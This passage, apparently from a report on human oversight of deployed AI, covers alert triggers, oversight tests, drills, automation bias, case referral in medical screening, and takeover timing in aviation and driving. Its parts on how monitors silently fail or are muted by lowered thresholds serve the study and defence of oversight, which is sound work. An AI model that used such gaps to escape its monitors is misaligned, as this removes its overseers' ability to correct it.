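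A periodic "still working" signal helps if software raises an alarm when the signal doesn't arrive. But a monitoring program can run normally while receiving no data, like the two radiology algorithms that Cook and colleagues found had stopped receiving images. The signal should therefore include how many cases and labels the trigger has processed since the previous signal. Regularly planting a test fault and confirming that the alert arrives is even better.

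Someone who is tired of alerts can also stop them by lowering the floor. If a manager lowers it from 98% to 96% without recording the change, later reports will show only good results. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each release and reassessing the performance claim whenever someone changes a threshold. The log should show the old and new values, who made the change and why. The provider can also compare the past year's results with the new floor to see which alerts the change would have removed.

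Finally, the notice may reach someone who has no authority to act, or several people who each expect another to respond. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, whether they can halt it, how their monitoring tools might fail and where they can escalate a problem. The researchers applied it to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk of diffuse responsibility.

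A deployer can reduce that risk by naming one recipient and a deputy for every hour the system runs, and giving both the power to stop it. The recipient should also have to acknowledge each alert, because otherwise the deployer knows only that the alert was sent.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can check many of these remedies from documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists such checks for human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time. Passing that check shows that the controls work, but not that the operator would know when to use them.

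*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with experiments. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare designs to find which helps overseers most.

Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they are expensive and require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one hospital may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

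The paper also points out that neither kind of test has an agreed standard to use as a pass mark. Without one, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. Small businesses without a compliance department would be especially unsure whether they comply. A year later, Gaube and colleagues still found compliance criteria difficult to put into practice.

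The paper suggests running experiments when a checklist gives no clear result. A provider can test accuracy triggers more thoroughly than this at moderate cost. False alerts, missed shortfalls and detection delay are properties of the software, so the provider can measure them on recorded data without volunteers. It needs the more expensive experiments only to measure the human response.

### Forced errors, replays and drills

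In Guide 6, AESIA (2025) suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs to test whether people trust it too much. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. It should work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one.

For the insulin pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. If a doctor catches all of 20 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 86%. The rate in daily work may be lower, because people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

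This tests the doctor's vigilance but not the trigger, because the doctor receives no alert. To test both, the provider could plant enough errors in a copy of the system to lower its accuracy below the minimum. The alert should then fire, and the tester can observe how the doctor responds.

A *replay* tests the trigger on real changes from the past. The provider feeds recorded cases through the system and the trigger in their original order, as if they were arriving live. If labels show when accuracy fell, the provider can calculate the detection delay. It can also count the alerts from periods when nothing was wrong.

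*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a partial example from two groups of British hospitals. Researchers ran 1,462 past chest X-rays through a monitoring platform, and results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after each image arrived. At one hospital group, the charts signalled a change in how often the AI tools reported four kinds of finding, such as a mass in the middle of the chest.

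The study tested feasibility and did not measure the tools' accuracy, so it cannot show whether any of the four signals reflected a real shortfall or whether the charts missed one. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alert, and the researchers did not correct for using many charts. With 40 charts, for example, about two false alerts would be normal. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

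In the study, the researchers could not analyse the second hospital group's images or AI outputs for drift, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and they extracted that group's data too late. A provider that wants to replay a slow decline may have to keep several years of data. Even then, a replay covers only the kinds of drift that have already happened, so the provider should also add artificial faults.

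A *drill* measures the whole time from a fault to a person's action. A hospital might plant a fault in a pump that is not connected to a patient, without warning the doctor on duty. The results could be:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The fault begins | 02:00 |
| The trigger fires | 02:04 |
| The message reaches the doctor's phone | 02:05 |
| The doctor reads it | 02:31 |
| The doctor stops the pump | 02:43 |

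The response took 43 minutes, and the message sat unread on the doctor's phone for 26 of them. A faster detector could save at most four minutes, so the hospital should first find a better way to wake the doctor. It should also repeat the drill at different hours and look at the slowest responses, because the average can look good even if nobody answered on one night.

### Tests from end to end

No published study appears to have tested an accuracy trigger all the way from a fall in accuracy to the alert and a person's response. A short search of arXiv and PubMed found none, although companies may have run such tests privately. The closest studies test what happens when an alarm starts an automatic response.

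In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied alarms for two AI models that control a simulated robot arm. They saved the state of the simulation at many points during each attempt at a task, so they could return to any point and compare what happened when the robot continued with what happened when it made a fixed recovery movement. They also calculated how much would be lost by stopping and starting again.

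In the main test, one model failed in 66 of 481 attempts. A simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of the failures. Its threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alert rate, but the rate on new attempts was about 7%. Restarts would have been worthwhile only if the rate had been about 1% or less.

The limit was so low because correct alarms saved little. They came at step 133 of 220 on average, so each saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 restarts. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 restarts because it discarded an attempt that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancelled out the savings from about 14 correct ones.

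The value of an alarm also depended on which responses were available. Only 14 of the 66 failed attempts ever reached a saved point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by continuing. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery movement. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the main tests, whether the alarm led to a restart or a recovery movement.

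Conventional measures of detection and timing would have been misleading. The monitors did better on them in 61 of 75 comparisons, but did better on the cost of acting on the alarms in none of 15. Some of the conventional measures were also too easy to score well on. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so counting steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

These results do not transfer directly to human oversight. The costs were assumptions, and no person took part. A person who looks at the robot before restarting it can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so a higher false-alert rate is tolerable. But the person also takes time to respond, and many of the alarms already came too late.

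Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar problem with language model agents. A second model predicted whether an agent would fail, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On one set of questions, these interventions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

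The interventions rescued some failing attempts but spoiled others that would have succeeded. If *p* is the usual failure rate, *r* the share of failures that become successes and *d* the share of successes that become failures, then:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these numbers on about 50 tasks before using the interventions. In one pilot, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant improvement was 2.8 percentage points.

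A deployer could run a similar pilot with people by giving them past cases with and without alerts. For a system that is right 98% of the time, alerts that fix half of its errors improve the result only if they spoil no more than about 1% of its right answers. Fifty ordinary cases would contain about one error, too few to estimate what share of errors the alerts fix, so the deployer should collect known errors and known right answers separately. To show with 95% confidence that alerts spoil no more than 1% of right answers, it would need to test at least 299 right answers and find none spoiled.

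## How do people respond to alerts and to the cases handed to them?

A trigger that works perfectly still achieves nothing if the overseer ignores the alert. The trigger also affects what people do when there is no alert, because most overseers check less when they expect to be alerted to problems. Automation researchers separate these two effects, a distinction they trace to work by Joachim Meyer. *Compliance* means acting when a warning arrives. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines *reliance* as treating the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

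In the insulin pump example, a doctor complies with the alert system by stopping the pump after an alert and relies on it by sleeping while the phone is silent. The purpose of alerts is to let the doctor rely on the system to some extent.

*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* describes a way to measure compliance, which comes from a study of reminders for clinicians. It compares how often people take a necessary action with and without the warning system. Compliance means that

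P(action | action needed, warning system) > P(action | action needed, no warning system)

If people are less likely to respond correctly with an alert than without one, they show *reactance*. Suppose doctors stop a faulty pump in 60% of drills without alerts. If they stop it in 85% of drills with alerts, they are complying. If they stop it in only 50%, they are showing reactance, and the hospital would be better off without the alerts. A hospital that runs drills only with alerts cannot tell compliance from reactance.

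### How false alerts affect compliance

When too many alarms need no action, people respond to all of them more slowly or not at all. Hospital staff call this *alarm fatigue*. With the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, a nurse would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. Some insulin pump users who were tired of alarms stopped using the automation.

Experiments on drivers suggest that false alerts reduce compliance, though not uniformly. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that a false alert can damage a warning system's credibility, making people less likely to comply next time. Early alerts risk seeming false because the danger may pass before it reaches the driver. A warning level set above the accuracy floor has the same drawback, so a provider should probably label these warnings differently from alerts about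 actual shortfalls.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored the warnings once the experiment included false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. But it also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

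People do not adjust their behaviour very precisely to the quality of the alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies people follow an alarm system less than they should, and so do worse than the system would alone. But people may also keep depending on a warning system that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon among other work. So a deployer can't count on overseers to work out for themselves how far to trust a trigger.

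The best evidence from daily medical work comes from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI classified some X-rays as highly suspicious but did not show this until the radiologist had finished reading. If the radiologist judged such an X-ray to be normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

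| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, although only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. So people do not always ignore alerts when a high share of them are false. Two likely reasons are that the alerts were rare, at about 20 per radiologist over the whole study, and that each one pointed to a place in the image, which the radiologist could check immediately. An email that says only "accuracy may have fallen" gives its reader much less to check. The study does not report how many of the rejected alerts were for women who had cancer, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes.

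### When no alert seems to mean no error

Missed problems should reduce reliance, just as false alerts reduce compliance. A doctor who once found a failing pump that had raised no alert has good reason to check the next one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. But they still detected fewer than people who did the task by hand, so they adjusted too little.

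A trigger that rarely misses anything creates the opposite problem, because staff may stop looking for faults when there is no alert. In the earlier example of a hospital group with 20 AI systems, 931 of the 933 checks without an alert were on systems that were working properly. Staff would learn to assume that a system without an alert was working, and would miss the problem in the other two cases. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that this complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices.

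Trusting silence in this way is a form of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a *commission error* is following the system's advice when it is wrong. Making the trigger more sensitive can prevent some omission errors, but it can also strengthen the habit of trusting silence, which causes such errors.

In the German screening study, the AI also tagged more than half of the X-rays as normal. Radiologists still read these, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for X-rays without a tag. The shorter time may be sensible, because normal X-rays are easier to read.

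The AI analysed every woman's X-rays but showed its results only to radiologists who chose to use its viewer. This allows a comparison between women whose X-rays had the same tag:

| X-rays the AI tagged as normal | Number | Cancers found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
| Neither radiologist used it | 107,164 | 25 | 23 |

Radiologists found cancer a little over half as often when at least one of them could see the tag. This is consistent with automation bias, but the evidence is weak because a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Any such loss was also much smaller than the AI's overall benefit. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support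 and 5.7 without it.

Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, so an organisation should not depend on its overseers staying suspicious. It can schedule some checks to happen whether or not there is an alert, such as the random control sample. It can also tell overseers what the trigger cannot detect. If police officers know that the trigger responds only to low confidence, they have less reason to assume a confident answer has been checked.

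### What to tell a person who receives a case

When a case-level trigger refers a case, the provider has to decide what the reviewer sees, including whether to show the system's tentative answer. Hiding that answer might seem wasteful.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online, showed each of them 80 photographs, and asked whether each photograph contained an animal. An AI model had been too unsure to decide on any of these photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its tentative answer was right for exactly half.

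For each photograph, participants saw one of four messages. They might learn that the model had deferred, what it predicted, both or neither. Everyone saw all four kinds of message, on different photographs. The accuracy figures for the last two rows below follow from the averages in the paper:

| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Neither message | 58.4% |
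| Both messages | about 59% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped them, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked harder, though the experiment did not test this. Showing people the model's prediction did harm, and when the model was wrong, those who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

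The model's predictions were right half the time, but they hurt more often than they helped. People already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right, so the prediction could add little. On the photographs it got wrong, more people started with the right answer and could be led to change it. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, and people tend to be unsure about referred cases.

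*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them. Among participants who saw the model's suggestions, 77% adopted them when they were right and 61% when they were wrong.

Hiding the answer does not fully solve the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. Then some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the AI withheld the predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

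These are the results for the diagnoses where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| | Treatment accuracy | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI withholds its prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns give the share of healthy patients treated and of ill patients left untreated, for each condition. Withholding the predictions returned needless treatments to their normal level, but clinicians still missed far more treatments than they did without any AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a prediction about a disease as a hint that the patient did not have it. Alternatively, the diseases the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. Every clinician in this group had confirmed in advance that a deferral gave no information about the diagnosis, so a brief explanation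 is evidently not enough to prevent these missed treatments.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more doctors and more older people, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

The wildlife experiment had one yes-or-no question per photograph, so people saw no AI answers when the AI deferred. The clinicians still saw some of the AI's answers when others were missing. A provider whose system gives several answers per case might do better to withhold all of them until the reviewer has recorded an independent decision. Nobody appears to have tested this exact design, although the alert in the German study also appeared only after the radiologist's own reading.

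### Simulated referral in breast screening

Most estimates of how much referral improves accuracy assume that people decide a referred case as they would have without AI, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study did not. Two influential studies rely on this assumption because they apply referral to past mammograms (breast X-rays) and use the decisions radiologists made at the time.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used two confidence thresholds. The AI cleared mammograms that it was confident were normal and flagged those it was confident showed cancer. For all the others, the simulation used the radiologist's original decision. The table shows results from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations:

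| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI decides confident cases, radiologist the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI and the radiologists did better together than either did alone. The AI did worse than the radiologists overall, but the combination helped because the AI was more accurate than they were on examinations where its confidence was high. The combination would also have cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist.

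The study counted only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had found during screening, so it cannot show how the AI would handle cancers that both missed. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed a more flexible method called CoDoC. It uses the AI's confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses from past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each confidence score. If the clinician is, it refers the case. Unlike a simple threshold, which is based only on how often the AI is wrong, CoDoC also accounts for whether clinicians do any better.

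CoDoC reduced false positives on British mammograms by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, according to the version of the paper published in 2023. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical, and no clinician received a case from the system during the study.

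Referral did not help every AI system that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For five commercial systems, CoDoC decided which X-rays from Bangladesh should go to a radiologist. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them but did not improve the two most accurate.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule based on confidence could have helped those two systems. They allowed CoDoC to refer cases in up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores, and even fitted it to the test cases themselves, which is normally not allowed. The improvement was still close to zero. The radiologists were so much less accurate than these systems that asking them made sense at almost no level of confidence.

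### Trials with real radiologists

The German screening study tested a later version of Vara's system in practice. Radiologists using it found more cancers without calling back more women, so there was still a benefit outside simulation. But they read every mammogram, including the ones tagged as normal, so the study did not test a system that decides alone. Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

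The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

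| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include those that screening missed. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

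This is the strongest evidence that an AI system can direct human attention well. However, the Swedish system sorts mammograms by the risk of cancer, not by how uncertain its predictions are. A mammogram that almost certainly shows cancer goes to two radiologists, even though the AI's confidence is high. A case-level trigger based on confidence would not refer it. Every mammogram in the trial also had at least one radiologist reader. The trial therefore supports giving more human attention to dangerous cases, but it provides little evidence about leaving cases to the AI when its confidence is high.

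### The hardest cases and the least practice

Referral gives people the cases that are hardest for the system and takes away the easy ones that would normally keep up their skills. An officer who once read every complaint now reads only the 15% that are unusual or contradictory. After a few years, a new officer may never have seen enough ordinary complaints to recognise an odd one.

Ben Green makes a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He draws on the "ironies of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations adopt an automated system because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to check its work. Checking is harder than the original job, and the automation can weaken the skills it requires.

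Green argues that the evidence is against human oversight of algorithms. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessment tools, but this typically made outcomes worse, such as when they detained people the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not reliably help people spot its mistakes, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more.

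A large review of experiments gives this some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with, as in these two tasks from one of the experiments:

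| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human oversight works worst when the AI most outperforms the person overseeing it.

But these findings apply only partly to referral. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the review, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance. Most of Green's evidence also concerns people who see an algorithm's advice on each case, whereas a reviewer who gets a referred case without the system's answer cannot simply follow it.

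Overall accuracy is also the wrong comparison for referral. What matters is who does better on the referred cases:

change in accuracy = share of cases referred × (people's accuracy on them − system's accuracy on them)

Suppose the police system refers 15% of complaints to officers and would have judged 70% of those correctly itself. If officers judge 80% of them correctly, referral raises overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If officers judge only 65% correctly, their extra work lowers overall accuracy by 0.75 points.

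An organisation cannot assume that people will be as accurate as usual on the cases a model hands them. In the wildlife project, individual volunteers judged 96% of ordinary photographs correctly. Participants in Bondi's experiment judged only about 60% of the photographs the model had deferred correctly. They were different people, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong, but the gap is too large to ignore. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too.

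New methods still often assume that people will handle the cases they receive well. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) controls the error rate among the answers a system releases, and builds on the idea that an organisation's experts can evaluate AI output by the same standards as their own work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) studied how an AI system for classifying documents routes its outputs to reviewers, but did not test the reviewers' decisions. It points out that oversight depends on both which outputs reach people and how competent those people are.

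### When referral helps

Referral works best when people and the system make different mistakes. On the British mammograms, the AI was less accurate than radiologists at clearing healthy women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women to radiologists, although age was not one of its inputs. Referring them would not have helped if radiologists had made as many mistakes on these cases as the AI did.

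A provider can check this before launch with a few hundred past cases near the confidence threshold. Reviewers decide the cases without seeing the system's answers, and the provider compares both sets of answers with the correct ones. Similarly, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) began by having 475 people rate 1,918 examples without help, to see whether combining human and AI ratings at some confidence threshold would be more accurate than using either alone. The provider should then repeat the comparison with real referrals, because telling people that the system has deferred can change their decisions.

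People are more likely to make different mistakes from the system's if they have information it lacks. In one American dataset that Dvijotham and colleagues used, radiologists could also look at three-dimensional breast images, and referring some cases to them worked better than relying on either the radiologists or the AI alone. Similarly, a police officer can phone the person who made a complaint. A reviewer who sees only the same text as the system has to find something in it that the system missed.

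Looking for more information takes time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking a result must be easier for the reviewer than accepting it uncritically. If the police allow six minutes per complaint and a phone call takes twenty, most officers will decide from the text alone. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 99 seconds reading examinations the AI had marked as highly suspicious, more than three times as long as they spent on untagged ones. They had time for this because so few examinations were marked this way.

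When a reviewer and the system disagree, the system's confidence may be a poor guide to which is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) had 23 expert quiz players compete in teams with AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. But when a player and the AI gave different answers, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right barely better than chance. For important cases, a second person who has seen neither answer is probably a better tie-breaker.

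Practice is easier to provide than the other conditions. A deployer can mix ordinary cases from the random control sample into each reviewer's queue, which keeps reviewers familiar with normal cases and also produces labels. Reviewers should not know which cases came from the sample, although this means losing the benefit of telling them that a case was referred.

Reviewers need the authority to reject the system's answer and to report that the system is failing. Green warns that organisations often blame reviewers for the system's errors without giving them this authority. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to use it.

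Green would instead make the institution responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This standard is demanding, but much of it fits referral well because the agency can measure whether people improve the decisions on referred cases. If they don't, adding reviewers will not help. The agency has to give reviewers better information, improve the system, or stop using it for those cases.

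## What should happen when nobody can respond in time?

Even a skilled reviewer with full authority is no help if the harm happens first. A provider can check for this by adding up how long each step takes. A person can prevent the harm only if

detection delay + notification + understanding + action < time to harm

Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment the shortfall begins. Notification time includes how long a message sits unread, and understanding time includes how long the overseer needs to find out what has gone wrong. The time to harm ends when damage occurs that nobody can fully undo. The draft European standard's clause on the "reaction timeframe" presumably calls for a calculation of this kind.

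Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide which payments should end, and holds each decision for 24 hours before acting on it. One morning, a broken data feed makes people's incomes look too high. Compare this with a self-driving car travelling at 108 km/h that loses sight of the lane markings 90 metres, or three seconds, before a bend.

| Step | Benefits decision | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 hours | 0.5 seconds |
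| Notification | 2 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| Understanding | 4 hours | 2 seconds |
| Action | 1 hour | 1 second |
| Total | 10 hours | 4 seconds |
| Time to harm | 24 hours | 3 seconds |

The office can cancel the wrong decisions with 14 hours to spare, but the car reaches the bend while the driver is still reacting. A better detector wouldn't solve this, because even if detection and the alarm were instant, the driver would only just finish reacting as the car reached the bend.

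The slow responses matter most, as they do in a drill. If the data feed breaks at 4 pm on a Friday, a 24-hour hold ends on Saturday afternoon, but nobody reads the email until Monday, so the office should count the hold in working days. A short hold also does little against a gradual fall in accuracy, which may take weeks to detect. By then most of the wrong decisions have taken effect, and the office can only trace them and pay the money back, which is too late for someone who has already lost their home.

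### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) traces the crash to speed sensors that ice crystals had probably blocked. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand through light turbulence while the captain was resting.

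| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is valid again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| Under 1 minute | The aircraft leaves the range in which it can fly safely |
| About 1.5 minutes | The captain returns |
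| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilot at the controls mostly kept raising it.

Both copilots noticed the speed problem within seconds, but they failed to understand it and respond effectively. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no cockpit message reported this. One message mentioned a maximum speed and none mentioned a minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and BEA could not rule out that the crew never identified the stall warning.

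The stall warning also stopped as the stall got worse. It depended on the angle at which the air met the wings, and the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem. An accuracy trigger can have the same flaw if it stops when its data become unusable.

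The crash is strong evidence that a person who takes control quickly may still not understand the situation. The copilots received control because the instruments had failed, so they had to work out what was happening from the same faulty readings that had made the autopilot disconnect. Neither had been trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude. BEA concluded that the safety plan relied on a crew being able to control the aircraft and diagnose the fault quickly, and that one surprise could leave them unable to do either.

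The crash is weaker evidence against handovers in general. It was a single accident, and the autopilot was not an AI system. BEA also studied other flights that lost their airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews apparently did not use the prescribed emergency manoeuvre either, but they survived. The crash also does not show that the autopilot should have carried on as before, because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. The procedure for pilots relied on suitable pitch and thrust settings. An autopilot that held such settings for the first minute might have given the crew time to think, though one accident cannot prove that this would have been safe.

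### The ten seconds a driver gets

International rules for cars, set out in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), avoid such an abrupt handover. They cover *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

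When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over. The car keeps driving in the meantime. UNECE explains in the regulation's first amendment that the car immediately suspends any built-in display the driver was using for something else, such as a film. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop unless the driver takes over. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

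Measured takeover times suggest that 10 seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but many of those experiments involved an urgent hazard. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator without an emergency, and takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

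The original regulation allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h. A later version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and took effect on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*. At the higher speed, the car travels much further before a slow driver takes over:

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average takeover) | 45 m | 98 m |
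| 10 seconds (normal minimum before the manoeuvre) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in the simulator) | 428 m | 928 m |

These takeover times measure when drivers resume control, not whether they understand the road ahead. The copilot of Air France 447 said "I have the controls" almost immediately after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not understand what the plane was doing.

Safety therefore depends mainly on the car. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 130 km/h, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. After the transition demand, it must drive without help for about 19 seconds and more than 500 metres. If a danger is closer than that, the car must brake or steer by itself. Broader UN rules on automated driving, which regulators worked on during 2025, also cover vehicles with no driver to hand over to.

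### When hundreds of cars ask at once

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so they send requests for help to staff elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that they could proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many of these requests came at once that they created a backlog.

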